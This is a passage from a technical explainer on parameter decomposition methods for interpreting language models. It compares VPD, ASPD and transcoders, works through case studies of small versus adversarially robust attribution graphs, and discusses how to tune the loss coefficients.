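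Their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), also uses rank-one pieces. But a feature of the model's activations switches each piece on or off, and training requires the active pieces to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the model's final output. ASPD has no penalty for failing to sum to the original weights and no loss for random or adversarial ablation, so it does not enforce either of the two kinds of faithfulness that VPD was designed to enforce.

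Cao and colleagues measured interpretability by intruder detection. To test editing, they removed the pieces with the largest effect on one feature of the matrix's output and compared the change in that feature with the change in the others. They divided this score by the score for removing random pieces, so a value above 1 is better than random.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
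|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Intruder detection, transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Intruder detection, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Editing, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Editing, transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Editing, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's subcomponents scored about at chance on interpretability, and ignoring small importances didn't change this. Removing subcomponents was also no more precise than removing random pieces. Braun and colleagues reported much better interpretability for VPD on their own model, close to that of transcoders.

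VPD's indirect training signal can explain only a small part of the gap. Cao and colleagues suggest that the signal is too indirect in deep models because it has to pass through all the later layers. This seems plausible, since damage to a single matrix may hardly change a large model's final output, which would make most of the matrix's subcomponents look unimportant. But when Cao and colleagues added a loss on the matrix's own output to VPD, the intruder scores rose only to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24.

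VPD's results are poor on these larger models, which parameter decomposition would have to handle, but there are reasons to be cautious about the comparison. VPD is sensitive to its importance coefficient, and Cao and colleagues used the same value for all three models. They found that the penalty was often too weak or too strong, but report that adjusting it automatically during training didn't change their conclusions. Their editing test defines success in terms of activation features, which may favour methods that build on activations. Neither measure in the table tests whether the pieces add up to the original weights or survive ablation in arbitrary combinations, which is where VPD should have the advantage.

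Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 components. They recovered parts of a known circuit that the model uses to predict which of two names should come next in a sentence. Removing one pair of query and key components from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern the circuit relies on.

In this decomposition, an average of 32 components per matrix are active on each token, or about 2,300 in the whole model. VPD averaged between eight and nine per matrix. But ASPD selects its active components with a form of batch top-k, so the researchers chose the 32 in advance, as in APD, and it isn't a measurement of how many components GPT-2 needs.

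## Explaining single predictions with few or many components

The language model measurements were averaged over a lot of text, but researchers often want to explain a single prediction. Even simple prompts tend to activate hundreds of subcomponents, which is too many to study by hand. In the VPD report, Braun and colleagues therefore look for the smaller set that matters for one next token. They run this search with and without random and adversarial masks, and it keeps more than ten times as many subcomponents with the masks.

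### Re-optimising the importances

Braun and colleagues freeze the model and all its subcomponents, and change only the causal importances. They start from the importances that VPD predicts for the prompt, and any subcomponent with an importance of zero there stays at zero. An optimiser then minimises

$$-\log p_{\text{masked}}(y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}$$

where $y$ is the token of interest, $p_{\text{masked}}(y)$ is the probability that the masked model gives it, and $\lambda$ is the importance coefficient. This is an easier task than VPD's own training, in which the masked model had to match all of the target model's probabilities at every position. Here it only has to make $y$ likely.

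The version with checks gives half the weight to random masks and half to adversarial ones. The version without them uses the importances themselves as masks, so everything unimportant is off. This second version tests whether the checks are needed at this stage. They might not be, because an optimiser that can't change the subcomponents can't create spurious ones.

VPD normally reuses the adversary's masks on other texts, which keeps the adversary from exploiting the interference in a single text. With only one prompt, this is impossible, and the adversary becomes too strong. Braun and colleagues therefore let it control only the subcomponents that were already active on the prompt, and draw the other masks at random.

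The surviving subcomponents become the nodes of a graph. An edge from subcomponent $c'$ to a later subcomponent $c$ has the strength

$$\Big(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\Big)^{*}\,a_{c'}\,g_{c'}$$

where $a$ is the inner activation, $g$ is the importance, and the star means that the gradient counts only direct effects, not those that pass through other subcomponents. These attributions have the same weakness as APD's: they can be far too small when a softmax is saturated.

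### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The two graphs give it these probabilities:

| Masks | Graph found without checks (6 subcomponents) | Graph found with checks (150 subcomponents) |
|---|---|---|
| Importances used as masks | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

When Braun and colleagues pruned with random masks but no adversary, they got a graph of 14 subcomponents, and adversarial masks again pushed the probability below 0.0005.

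The six subcomponents in the smallest graph form two pathways. Four carry information about gender. Two of these are in layer 0's MLP at the position of "princess", and the other two, a value and an output subcomponent in layer 3's attention, move the information to "lost". The remaining two subcomponents are in layer 2's MLP, where they respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

Both pathways seem real. They correspond almost exactly to the most strongly attributed subcomponents in the two main pathways of the larger graph. Removing the layer 3 output subcomponent from the otherwise intact target model also changes its top prediction to "his".

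The six subcomponents chosen for the "princess" sentence still give "her" a probability of 0.895 when "lady" replaces "princess" and all other subcomponents are off. (The figure for "princess" is the same, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.) The explanation carries over much less well when random masks leave the other subcomponents partly on. The probability is then only 0.275, compared with 0.969 for "princess".

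The six subcomponents also leave out the step in which the target model's query and key subcomponents direct attention to the previous token. None of the six is in a query or key matrix, so each head spreads its attention evenly over the three tokens. The third that falls on "princess" is evidently enough. In a longer sentence, evenly spread attention would dilute the information about gender, so the six subcomponents would probably do worse.

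The results for "The prince lost his crown" are similar. The target model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The graph found with checks has 160 subcomponents and gives "his" a probability of 0.383 under adversarial masks. It shares 95 subcomponents at the same positions with the princess graph, which has 150, but it doesn't include the pathway for femaleness. Pruning without checks again leaves six subcomponents, and the resulting graph is again not robust to the adversary.

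The four subcomponents that carry gender in this small graph are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When Braun and colleagues ran the princess prompt with the prince's six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them. The target model also switches to "his" when it loses one subcomponent of the female pathway, which fits this explanation.

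### Why six subcomponents can beat the whole model

Six subcomponents predict "her" with more confidence than the full model does. Braun and colleagues explain that the small graph leaves out computation in the full model that favours other answers.

A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose there are only two possible answers, "her" and a rival. Component $A$ adds 3 to the score of "her", $B$ adds 6 to the rival's score, and $C$ subtracts 4 from it. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

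| Components on | Score of "her" | Score of rival | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$ and $C$ (the full model) | 3 | 2 | 0.73 |
| $A$ alone | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 3 | 6 | 0.05 |
| $A$ and $C$ | 3 | −4 | 0.999 |

Without checks, $A$ alone scores best. It gives a higher probability than the full model, and adding $C$ would raise the probability too little to offset the extra penalty. But if $C$ counts as unimportant, an adversary can remove it and leave $B$ on, which reduces the probability to 0.05. With checks, keeping $C$ is therefore worth the extra penalty. The probability is then 0.999 with $B$ off and never falls below the full model's 0.73.

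$B$ is missing from both explanations, although it is the reason the full model isn't more confident. The loss falls as the probability of "her" rises, so keeping a component that lowers that probability doesn't help to minimise the loss.

The same seems to be true of the real graphs. Braun and colleagues take the small graphs' near-perfect scores as further evidence that these graphs are unfaithful. But the 150-subcomponent graph also overshoots the target model, with a probability of 1.000 when its importances are used as the masks. By that standard, neither graph explains why the target model assigns a probability of 0.586. In an appendix, they describe an alternative loss that requires the masked model to match all of the target model's probabilities at the chosen position. That loss would be better for explaining the model's uncertainty, though it would probably keep more subcomponents.

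### Closing a bracket

The second case study uses the text `<u,v>`. After "v", the target model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Pruning with checks keeps 158 subcomponents, while pruning without them keeps 14. Those 14 predict the bracket correctly on their own but fail completely under adversarial masks.

As with the princess, the small graph identifies parts that the model uses. Its two most strongly attributed subcomponents, in the MLPs of layers 2 and 3, are also the top two in the larger graph. Removing one or the other from the target model lowers the probability to 0.243 or 0.158, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favours other delimiters, such as a round bracket, so it still predicts that something will close but no longer predicts the right delimiter.

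Braun and colleagues also removed a group of five subcomponents that write the output of layer 1's attention at "v". They did this in the target model and in the larger graph:

| Run | Probability of the closing bracket |
|---|---|
| Target model, intact | 0.547 |
| Target model without the five | 0.015 |
| Larger graph without the five, adversarial masks | 0.021 |
| Larger graph without the five, importances used as masks | about 1.000 |

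This is perhaps the most convincing result in the case studies. A plain ablation with no adversary shows that the target model needs these subcomponents. Yet the score is perfect without them when the importances are used as masks, so optimising for that score would not favour keeping them. The pathway that Braun and colleagues trace through the 14-subcomponent graph bypasses layer 1's attention. It takes information about the opening bracket from the token itself and from layer 0, and moves it through layer 2.

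In the larger graph, but not the small one, the two attention layers partly work in sequence. Layer 1 moves some information about the opening bracket to "v", which helps trigger a query in layer 2 for an opening delimiter.

Some of the difference in size could come from the importance coefficient rather than the masks. For the princess prompt, Braun and colleagues used a coefficient of 1.0 without checks and 0.09 with them, so the pressure toward a small graph was also about eleven times as strong without checks. The bracket runs are a better comparison because their coefficients were closer, at 0.1 and 0.05. Another run with checks, for the weaker prediction of a closing bracket right after "u", also used 0.1 and kept 162 subcomponents. The checks therefore seem to account for most of the difference, although these runs don't show how many subcomponents the princess graph would have had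 at equal coefficients.

### Two readings of the small graphs

On a favourable reading, the small graphs are useful summaries. The six subcomponents are enough to predict "her", they belong to pathways that the target model uses, and a person can understand them in a few minutes. Braun and colleagues say that the 14-subcomponent graph highlights some core pathways, and they don't try to explain the 150-subcomponent graph in full.

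But an importance of zero also marks a subcomponent as safe to remove, and in that sense the small graphs are wrong about most of the subcomponents that matter. For example, someone who wanted to edit how the model handles commas might conclude from the small bracket graph that layer 1's attention was safe to change, and would then break the model's ability to close brackets.

The small graphs are therefore reasonable for identifying which parts can produce the prediction on their own, but bad for identifying which parts the model needs. A subcomponent's presence in a small graph is some evidence that it matters, especially if an ablation in the target model confirms it, but its absence is hardly any evidence that it doesn't matter.

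### How complete are the larger graphs?

Braun and colleagues say that the 150-subcomponent graph still misses some of the relevant computation, because adversarial masks lower the probability of "her" to 0.443. The right comparison is with the target model's probability of 0.586, rather than 1. The adversary can leave nearly everything on, which roughly restores the target model, so even a perfect graph couldn't score much above 0.586 in this test. The shortfall is about a quarter for both the princess and prince prompts.

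The true shortfall is probably larger, because the test uses a four-step search and the importances were optimised to withstand a search of exactly that length. When Braun and colleagues tested the whole decomposition, longer searches did far more damage, and they may well do so here.

The graphs could also be too large in some respects. Braun and colleagues argue that all 150 subcomponents probably play some role, since the optimiser would otherwise have removed them, but that role may be very small. In the bracket graph, three subcomponents write the output of layer 3's attention at "v", and removing two of them from the target model only lowers the probability from 0.547 to 0.498. The third seems to matter mainly because it sets the typical size of later activations. Other subcomponents may be there only to block masks tuned to the interference in this one prompt, despite the limits on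 the adversary. So 150 is not a count of the mechanisms behind "her", and the true number could be higher or lower.

### Do other subnetwork methods share the fault?

Many interpretability researchers look for subnetworks, meaning small sets of neurons, attention heads or weights that are enough to perform a task. Braun and colleagues believe a large fraction of this work has the same problem as their small graphs. In their forum post they say, more mildly, that the results cast "some doubt" on the faithfulness of such subnetworks.

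They mainly criticize methods that learn a mask for each part of a network and then use the masks directly as the ablations. They think the resulting subnetworks are very unlikely to survive adversarial ablation, in which the removed parts may be partly on.

One strength of the argument is that the subcomponents were frozen in these experiments, so pruning couldn't have changed the decomposition. The small graphs were faulty because each subset was chosen by how well it performed with everything else off. A method that selects attention heads or neurons this way could go wrong for the same reason.

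But this is an argument by analogy from a handful of short prompts on one small model. Braun and colleagues infer the weakness of earlier methods from how they work, rather than from an adversarial test of the subnetworks those methods found. There are also some differences that could make the earlier methods more reliable:

- They learned masks for sets of inputs, while each small graph only had to work on one prompt. It is harder to find a subset that gets the right answer by accident on hundreds of prompts.
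- A method that requires the subnetwork to match the full model's output distribution gives no reward for beating it. The small graphs were free to drop everything that favoured other answers.
- Some methods replace a removed part's activation with its average or with its value on another input, instead of setting it to zero. This leaves later layers with more normal inputs, though the result then depends on which replacement the researcher chose.

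None of these differences guarantees faithfulness, because a method that always removed parts together would still miss pairs whose effects cancel. If a subnetwork fails an adversarial test, that counts against a claim that the rest of the network is irrelevant, but it doesn't refute a claim that the subnetwork is sufficient for a task.

Full robustness is too strict a requirement, so a fair test of a published subnetwork would search for one set of masks that does damage across many inputs. It would then confirm the result with plain ablations in the full model, as in the bracket example. Until someone does this for a range of published subnetworks, the case studies are a good reason to distrust claims that the omitted parts don't matter, but we can't infer from them how many of those claims are false.

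## Choosing the loss coefficients when the right answer is unknown

The number of subcomponents that count as active depends on the importance coefficient, which the researcher must choose. On a toy model, they can try several values and keep the one that recovers the expected mechanisms. A language model's mechanisms aren't known in advance, so although the researcher can compare the active count and reconstruction error of each run, they can't tell from these which run is correct.

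### Why the lowest loss doesn't settle it

The obvious idea is to keep the run with the lowest total loss, but the coefficient is part of that total. Suppose $E(N)$ is the lowest error that a decomposition can reach with $N$ active subcomponents, and training minimises $E(N)+\beta N$. At the minimum,

$$\frac{dE}{dN}=-\beta$$

so one more active subcomponent would reduce the error by exactly as much as it adds to the penalty. Choosing $\beta$ therefore means choosing how much error a subcomponent must remove to be worth keeping. A smaller $\beta$ never gives a higher minimum, so comparing totals would always favour the smallest value in the sweep.

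For some networks, the choice of $\beta$ hardly matters. Suppose each subcomponent removes a fixed amount of error, and training keeps the ones that remove more than $\beta$. If three subcomponents remove 0.25 each and twenty others remove 0.0001 each, training keeps the same three for any $\beta$ between 0.0001 and 0.25. If the amounts instead keep halving (0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on), the choice matters more, because each time $\beta$ is halved from 0.25, training keeps one more subcomponent.

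| $\beta$ | Kept when there is a clear gap | Kept when the amounts keep halving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 8 |

When there is a clear gap, a hundredfold change in the coefficient makes no difference. The toy models of superposition are close to this case, but language models are probably closer to having no clear gap. In the VPD report, Braun and colleagues write that subcomponents lie on a continuous scale, affecting the output to a larger or smaller degree. This fits their measurements, in which the inactive subcomponents together had a noticeable effect.

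### The settings that worked for SPD

Bushnaq and colleagues publish one set of values for each toy model. They set the coefficients of the other losses to 1 and varied the rest:

| Target model | Importance coefficient | Exponent $p$ | Subcomponents per matrix | Batch size | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 features | 0.003 | 1 | 20 | 4,096 | 40,000 |
| Superposition, 40 features | 0.0001 | 2 | not stated | 4,096 | 40,000 |
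| Compressed computation, one layer | 0.00001 | 2 | 100 | 2,048 | 30,000 |
| Two layers | 0.00001 | 2 | 400 | 2,048 | 50,000 |
| Three layers | 0.000005 | 2 | 500 | 2,048 | 200,000 |

(The versions of the superposition models with an extra identity matrix used the same coefficients as the versions without it.)

The highest coefficient is 600 times the lowest, which looks bad for a method that is supposed to need little tuning. But the raw numbers exaggerate the difference. In the single-subcomponent illustration from the section on SPD, the best importance is one half when the subcomponent's effect on the output is $a=\sqrt{3\beta}$, for $p=1$ and $p=2$ alike. The mean squared error also averages over the $n$ outputs, so an error in just one of them has only $1/n$ of the weight. Correcting for this gives

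$$a=\sqrt{3\beta n}$$

which is 0.21 for the five-feature model, 0.11 for the forty-feature model, 0.055 for the one-layer and two-layer networks, and 0.039 for the three-layer network. In terms of effect size, the range is therefore about fivefold. (The layerwise loss adds more error to the total, but this lowers each figure by at most 30%.)

A fivefold range in effect size still corresponds to a thirtyfold range in the coefficient. Someone who took the value for the five-feature model and corrected it only for the number of outputs would start far from the value Bushnaq and colleagues used for three layers. It is unclear whether that would have mattered, because the table lists values that worked but not how far each could move before the decomposition failed.

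A loss coefficient is robust if a wide range of values works on a single model. The evidence for this range comes from the sweep on the one-layer network, which shows clear failures at both ends but doesn't locate the edges precisely. Bushnaq and colleagues also expect that many values of $p$ would give similar results on the superposition models, but they don't report testing this. The table can't isolate the effect of any one setting, because the exponent, the number of subcomponents and the length of training also changed between models. Their claim that the coefficient needs less precise tuning than APD's $k$ is plausible, but it seems to rest mostly on their experience of tuning both methods.

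### Four heuristics, tried on a language model

In an appendix, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest four ways to choose the balance between reconstruction and minimality. They had larger models partly in mind, but had only decomposed toy models at the time.

**Negligible loss of performance.** The decomposed model should do almost as well as the original on the training data. For language models, they suggest judging the difference by scaling curves, which is the idea behind pretraining compute recovered. VPD's decomposition recovers only 11.8% when just the active subcomponents are on. A lower minimality coefficient would presumably help, but the heuristic gives no lower limit, and even a coefficient of zero would satisfy it. It also doesn't specify which masks to use, and VPD's score ranged from 8% to 82% depending on the researchers' choice of masks.

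**Interference.** Bushnaq and colleagues advise keeping the reconstruction losses no larger than the noise from unused mechanisms could explain (see the section on SPD). On the pentagon, estimating this noise takes a few lines of arithmetic. On a language model, one would need to know the number of mechanisms, their directions and strengths, and how later layers pass the noise on, most of which the decomposition is supposed to find out. One could estimate the noise from a preliminary decomposition and then adjust the coefficient, but any mistakes in that decomposition would affect the estimate.

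Interference may not explain all of VPD's error. If the inactive subcomponents added only noise, switching them off should improve the model's predictions or leave them unchanged, unless other weights had adapted to the noise. But switching them off made predictions of real text clearly worse, so many of them were probably useful. This suggests that the coefficient was too high or that training hadn't separated the mechanisms well enough.

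As stated, this heuristic only detects coefficients that are too high. It could also detect ones that are too low, because an error far below the expected noise would suggest that some subcomponents only reproduce the noise.

**Known mechanisms.** If a researcher knows some of the mechanisms, a decomposition with well-chosen coefficients should recover them. This is the most useful of the four ideas because it can reveal a coefficient that is too low, which would make several subcomponents count as important for a mechanism that needs only one. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a language model's embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector and should have one mechanism per vocabulary item.

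VPD left this matrix out, so its published decomposition can't be judged this way. Including it would be awkward because one full subcomponent per token would take about 2.6 billion numbers, given 50,277 tokens and vectors with 768 entries, and the model has only 67 million parameters. The test might also be too easy, because removing a token's whole vector is a drastic change. A wide range of coefficients would probably keep the right subcomponent on, including some much too high for mechanisms with smaller effects.

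If no mechanisms are known, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest planting one, such as an identity matrix inserted at some layer of the language model, as they did in the superposition models. A planted identity matrix in VPD's target model would need 768 subcomponents, nearly all of them in constant use. With VPD's coefficients, a subcomponent that is fully on everywhere adds about 0.0017 to the loss at each token position, counting both the importance and frequency penalties. All 768 would add 1.3, while the finished run's reconstruction and sparsity losses total about 0.63. Training could then lower the total loss by dropping the directions of the identity that the model uses least, so an incomplete identity wouldn't necessarily mean the coefficient was wrong for ordinary mechanisms.

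Planting several small mechanisms with different effect sizes might be a better test. The weakest one that the decomposition recovered would show roughly where the threshold was. However, mechanisms added by hand may be easier to separate from the rest of the network than those learned in training.

As a sanity check, the unmasked sum of all the subcomponents should perform as well as the target model. VPD passes this check, but passing helps little in choosing the importance coefficient. Bushnaq and colleagues add that at least some importances should be 1 on most inputs, and that the coefficient is probably too high if they aren't.

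This worked on the toy networks, where high coefficients pushed necessary importances far below 1. It may be less sensitive for VPD, which ends training with an exponent of 0.4. In the single-subcomponent illustration, the best importance at that exponent is either 0 or at least 0.75, whatever the coefficient. A coefficient that is too high would then mostly remove subcomponents altogether, and the remaining ones could still have high importances.

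### The training recipe for VPD

For VPD, Braun and colleagues offer a more practical recipe, drawn from their work on the language model and a range of toy models. They recommend judging a decomposition mainly by two measurements:

- The reconstruction error under adversarial masks, found by a fresh search on each batch.
- L0, the average number of subcomponents with an importance above zero at each token position, compared with the ranks of the original matrices.

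The fresh search finds a larger error than the adversary that runs during training. At the end of the main run, it found an error of 0.93 on evaluation data, compared with 0.57 for the training adversary. Part of this difference may arise because the training loss masks only a random subset of the matrices at each position. The result also depends on the number of search steps, so a sweep should use the same search for every run. Even then, a ranking based on 20 steps might change at 80.

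L0 is a looser guide. Braun and colleagues say it should be significantly smaller than the rank. The main run's eight or nine subcomponents per matrix easily meet this standard, but so would fifty. A researcher can therefore use the standard to rule out useless decompositions, but not to choose among the rest.

The recipe divides the settings into those to tune and those to leave alone:

| Setting | Value for the language model | Advice |
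|---|---|---|
| Importance coefficient | 0.0002 | Tune; one of the most sensitive settings |
| Learning rate | 0.00005, falling to a tenth of that | Tune |
| Adversary's learning rate | 0.01 | Tune together with the main learning rate |
| Frequency coefficient | 0.0001 | Start at half the importance coefficient |
| Number of subcomponents | 38,912 | Provide more than needed, ideally up to about twice as many |
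| Δ coefficient | 10,000,000 | Raise tenfold at a time |
| Both reconstruction coefficients | 0.5 | Keep fixed, to set the scale for the others |
| Exponent $p$ | Falls from 2 to 0.4 | Keep this schedule |

The first three usually need the most work. Braun and colleagues don't prescribe an order beyond that, but a researcher can deal with some of the settings separately because they have their own tests. The test for the Δ coefficient was described earlier. To test the number of subcomponents, a researcher can plot their average importances on a logarithmic scale at the end of an exploratory run. The plot typically drops sharply between alive and dead subcomponents. The position of this drop shows how many subcomponents the decomposition uses at all, not how many a given token needs. The advice is to provide roughly twice as many subcomponents as the decomposition uses. The main run provided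 almost four times as many, but the capacity experiments suggest that this did little harm.

The importance coefficient has no such test. Extreme values fail visibly, as they did on the toy network, but the researcher has to choose among the values in between.

The importance and frequency coefficients also need tuning together, because raising either one makes the decomposition sparser. Their combined penalty on a subcomponent that is fully on is

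$$0.0002\times\big(1+\tfrac12\log_2(1+s)\big)$$

per use, where $s$ is the number of positions in the batch at which it is active. A batch has 64 texts of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions. For a subcomponent active at a single position, the penalty is 0.0003. For one active at 1% of positions it is about 0.001, and for one that is always active it is 0.0017. The frequency term therefore makes up most of the penalty for any subcomponent in regular use, although its coefficient is the smaller of the two. If a researcher doubled the frequency coefficient and left the other one alone, the penalty at 1% would rise by about 80%.

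These figures also make a coefficient of 0.0002 easier to interpret. At that value, a subcomponent used at 1% of positions is worth keeping if it lowers the reconstruction loss by more than about 0.001 each time it is used. Choosing the threshold still takes judgment.

### What a sweep costs

The falling exponent makes it hard to tell early whether a run is bad and should be stopped. L0 starts high and decreases throughout training, so its final value is hard to predict from early ones. Braun and colleagues find that the importance loss is a better early predictor of the final L0. A shorter run with a compressed schedule would take less compute, but the coefficient that suits it might not suit the full run.

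The main run took 400,000 steps, after a 400-step warm-up that only fitted the subcomponents to the original weights. Each step makes four forward and backward passes through the masked model. One uses random masks, two only improve the adversary's masks, and the last updates the adversary's masks and the decomposition together. Without the adversary, a single pass would be enough. These passes take a fair amount of compute because the subcomponents hold about 121 million numbers, more than four times as many as the matrices they replace.

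Together, these passes and the training of the transformer that predicts the importances take roughly four times the compute that trained the target model. The adversary accounts for over a third of that total. This estimate is based on the network sizes and the usual rule that compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. Braun and colleagues list their settings in detail and link to the configuration file and logs of the main run, but they don't give the hardware or running time in the written recipe.

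Trying every combination of three values for each of the three most sensitive settings would take 27 runs and, by the estimate above, more than a hundred times the compute used to train the model. Braun and colleagues mention "extensive hyperparameter sweeps" across the models they have decomposed, but they don't say how many runs these involved. The additional language model runs they list vary the random seed or the number of subcomponents, remove the adversarial loss, or add a loss on hidden activations. They don't mention changing the importance coefficient in any of these runs, though that would have been the most informative comparison for the trade-off between minimality and faithfulness.

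Tuning on a small model and carrying the settings over would take much less compute. Braun and colleagues did some of their early tuning on toy models and on a model trained on simple children's stories, but they expect most of the settings to need adjustment for each new model. Cao and colleagues' experience supports this, since a single coefficient was often too weak or too strong across their three models.

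### Agreement between runs

One way to choose the coefficient might be to repeat each run with a different random seed and keep the value at which the runs agree best. This doesn't require knowing the network's mechanisms in advance, and agreement would suggest that the method had found something real.

Braun and colleagues measured the agreement between five decompositions that differed only in their seeds. For each subcomponent in one run, they found the most similar one in another run and averaged the cosine similarities:

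| Objects compared | Similarity after training | Similarity before training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Writing directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The runs agree far better than chance, but a similarity of 0.28 is low if there is supposed to be one correct set of subcomponents. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained in the standard way, to reproduce each layer's activations, and 0.44 when trained on the final output, as VPD is.

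Braun and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case disagreement between seeds wouldn't mean any run was wrong. Agreement doesn't prove correctness either. Singular value decomposition gives essentially the same answer every time, but it can't find the five columns of the pentagon. Comparing seeds might help to reject a coefficient that gives erratic results, but choosing the most consistent value could easily favour a decomposition that is simple and wrong. It would also multiply the compute needed for the sweep by the number of seeds.

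### Proposals for easier tuning

Adjusting the coefficients automatically can avoid a sweep, but it didn't fix VPD's poor results in Cao and colleagues' experiments. The researcher also still has to choose a target for the adjustment, such as a certain L0 or a certain error.

Braun and colleagues propose reducing the compute VPD needs by decomposing a model on only part of its data, such as text about one subject, to recover only the subcomponents relevant to that subject. They haven't tested whether this reduces compute. Training on such narrow data could also create spurious computations in unused parts of the network, a risk Christensen and Smith faced with their two sentences. The resulting decomposition would also provide little evidence about whether its subcomponents were safe to remove on other text.

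For grouping subcomponents into larger components, Braun and colleagues have a simple way to choose the coefficient $\alpha$, the number of bits per rank in the description length. Take two rank-one components that are active equally often, and let $q$ be the probability that one is active when the other is. With $k$ components in total, merging them shortens the description if

$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

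With 10,000 components and $\alpha=6.6$, the method merges pairs that are active together more than half the time. At $\alpha=60$, they have to be active together about 90% of the time. A researcher can therefore decide how often two components must be active together to be merged, and work out $\alpha$ from that. Braun and colleagues say they didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully.

The most ambitious proposal is to stop fixing the importance threshold before training. Instead of a single importance, the predicting network would output a cut-off for each subcomponent on each input, which is how strong the preference for short descriptions must be before the subcomponent is dropped. In the single-subcomponent illustration with $p=1$, the importance of a subcomponent with effect $a$ reaches zero at $\beta=2a^2/3$, so effects of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 would have cut-offs of about 0.17, 0.0067 and 0.0017.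 A reader would see the two stronger subcomponents at $\beta=0.003$ and all three at $\beta=0.001$. One decomposition could then give a short, rough explanation or a long, accurate one.

This is untested, and it might be hard to train because a single set of subcomponents would have to work at every setting of the coefficient. The coefficient affects the subcomponents as well as the importances, and the best way to divide a matrix for a rough explanation may differ from the best way for a precise one. If a single set did work, researchers could report the whole curve of error against active count from one run, and readers could check whether a conclusion depended on the choice of point on the curve.
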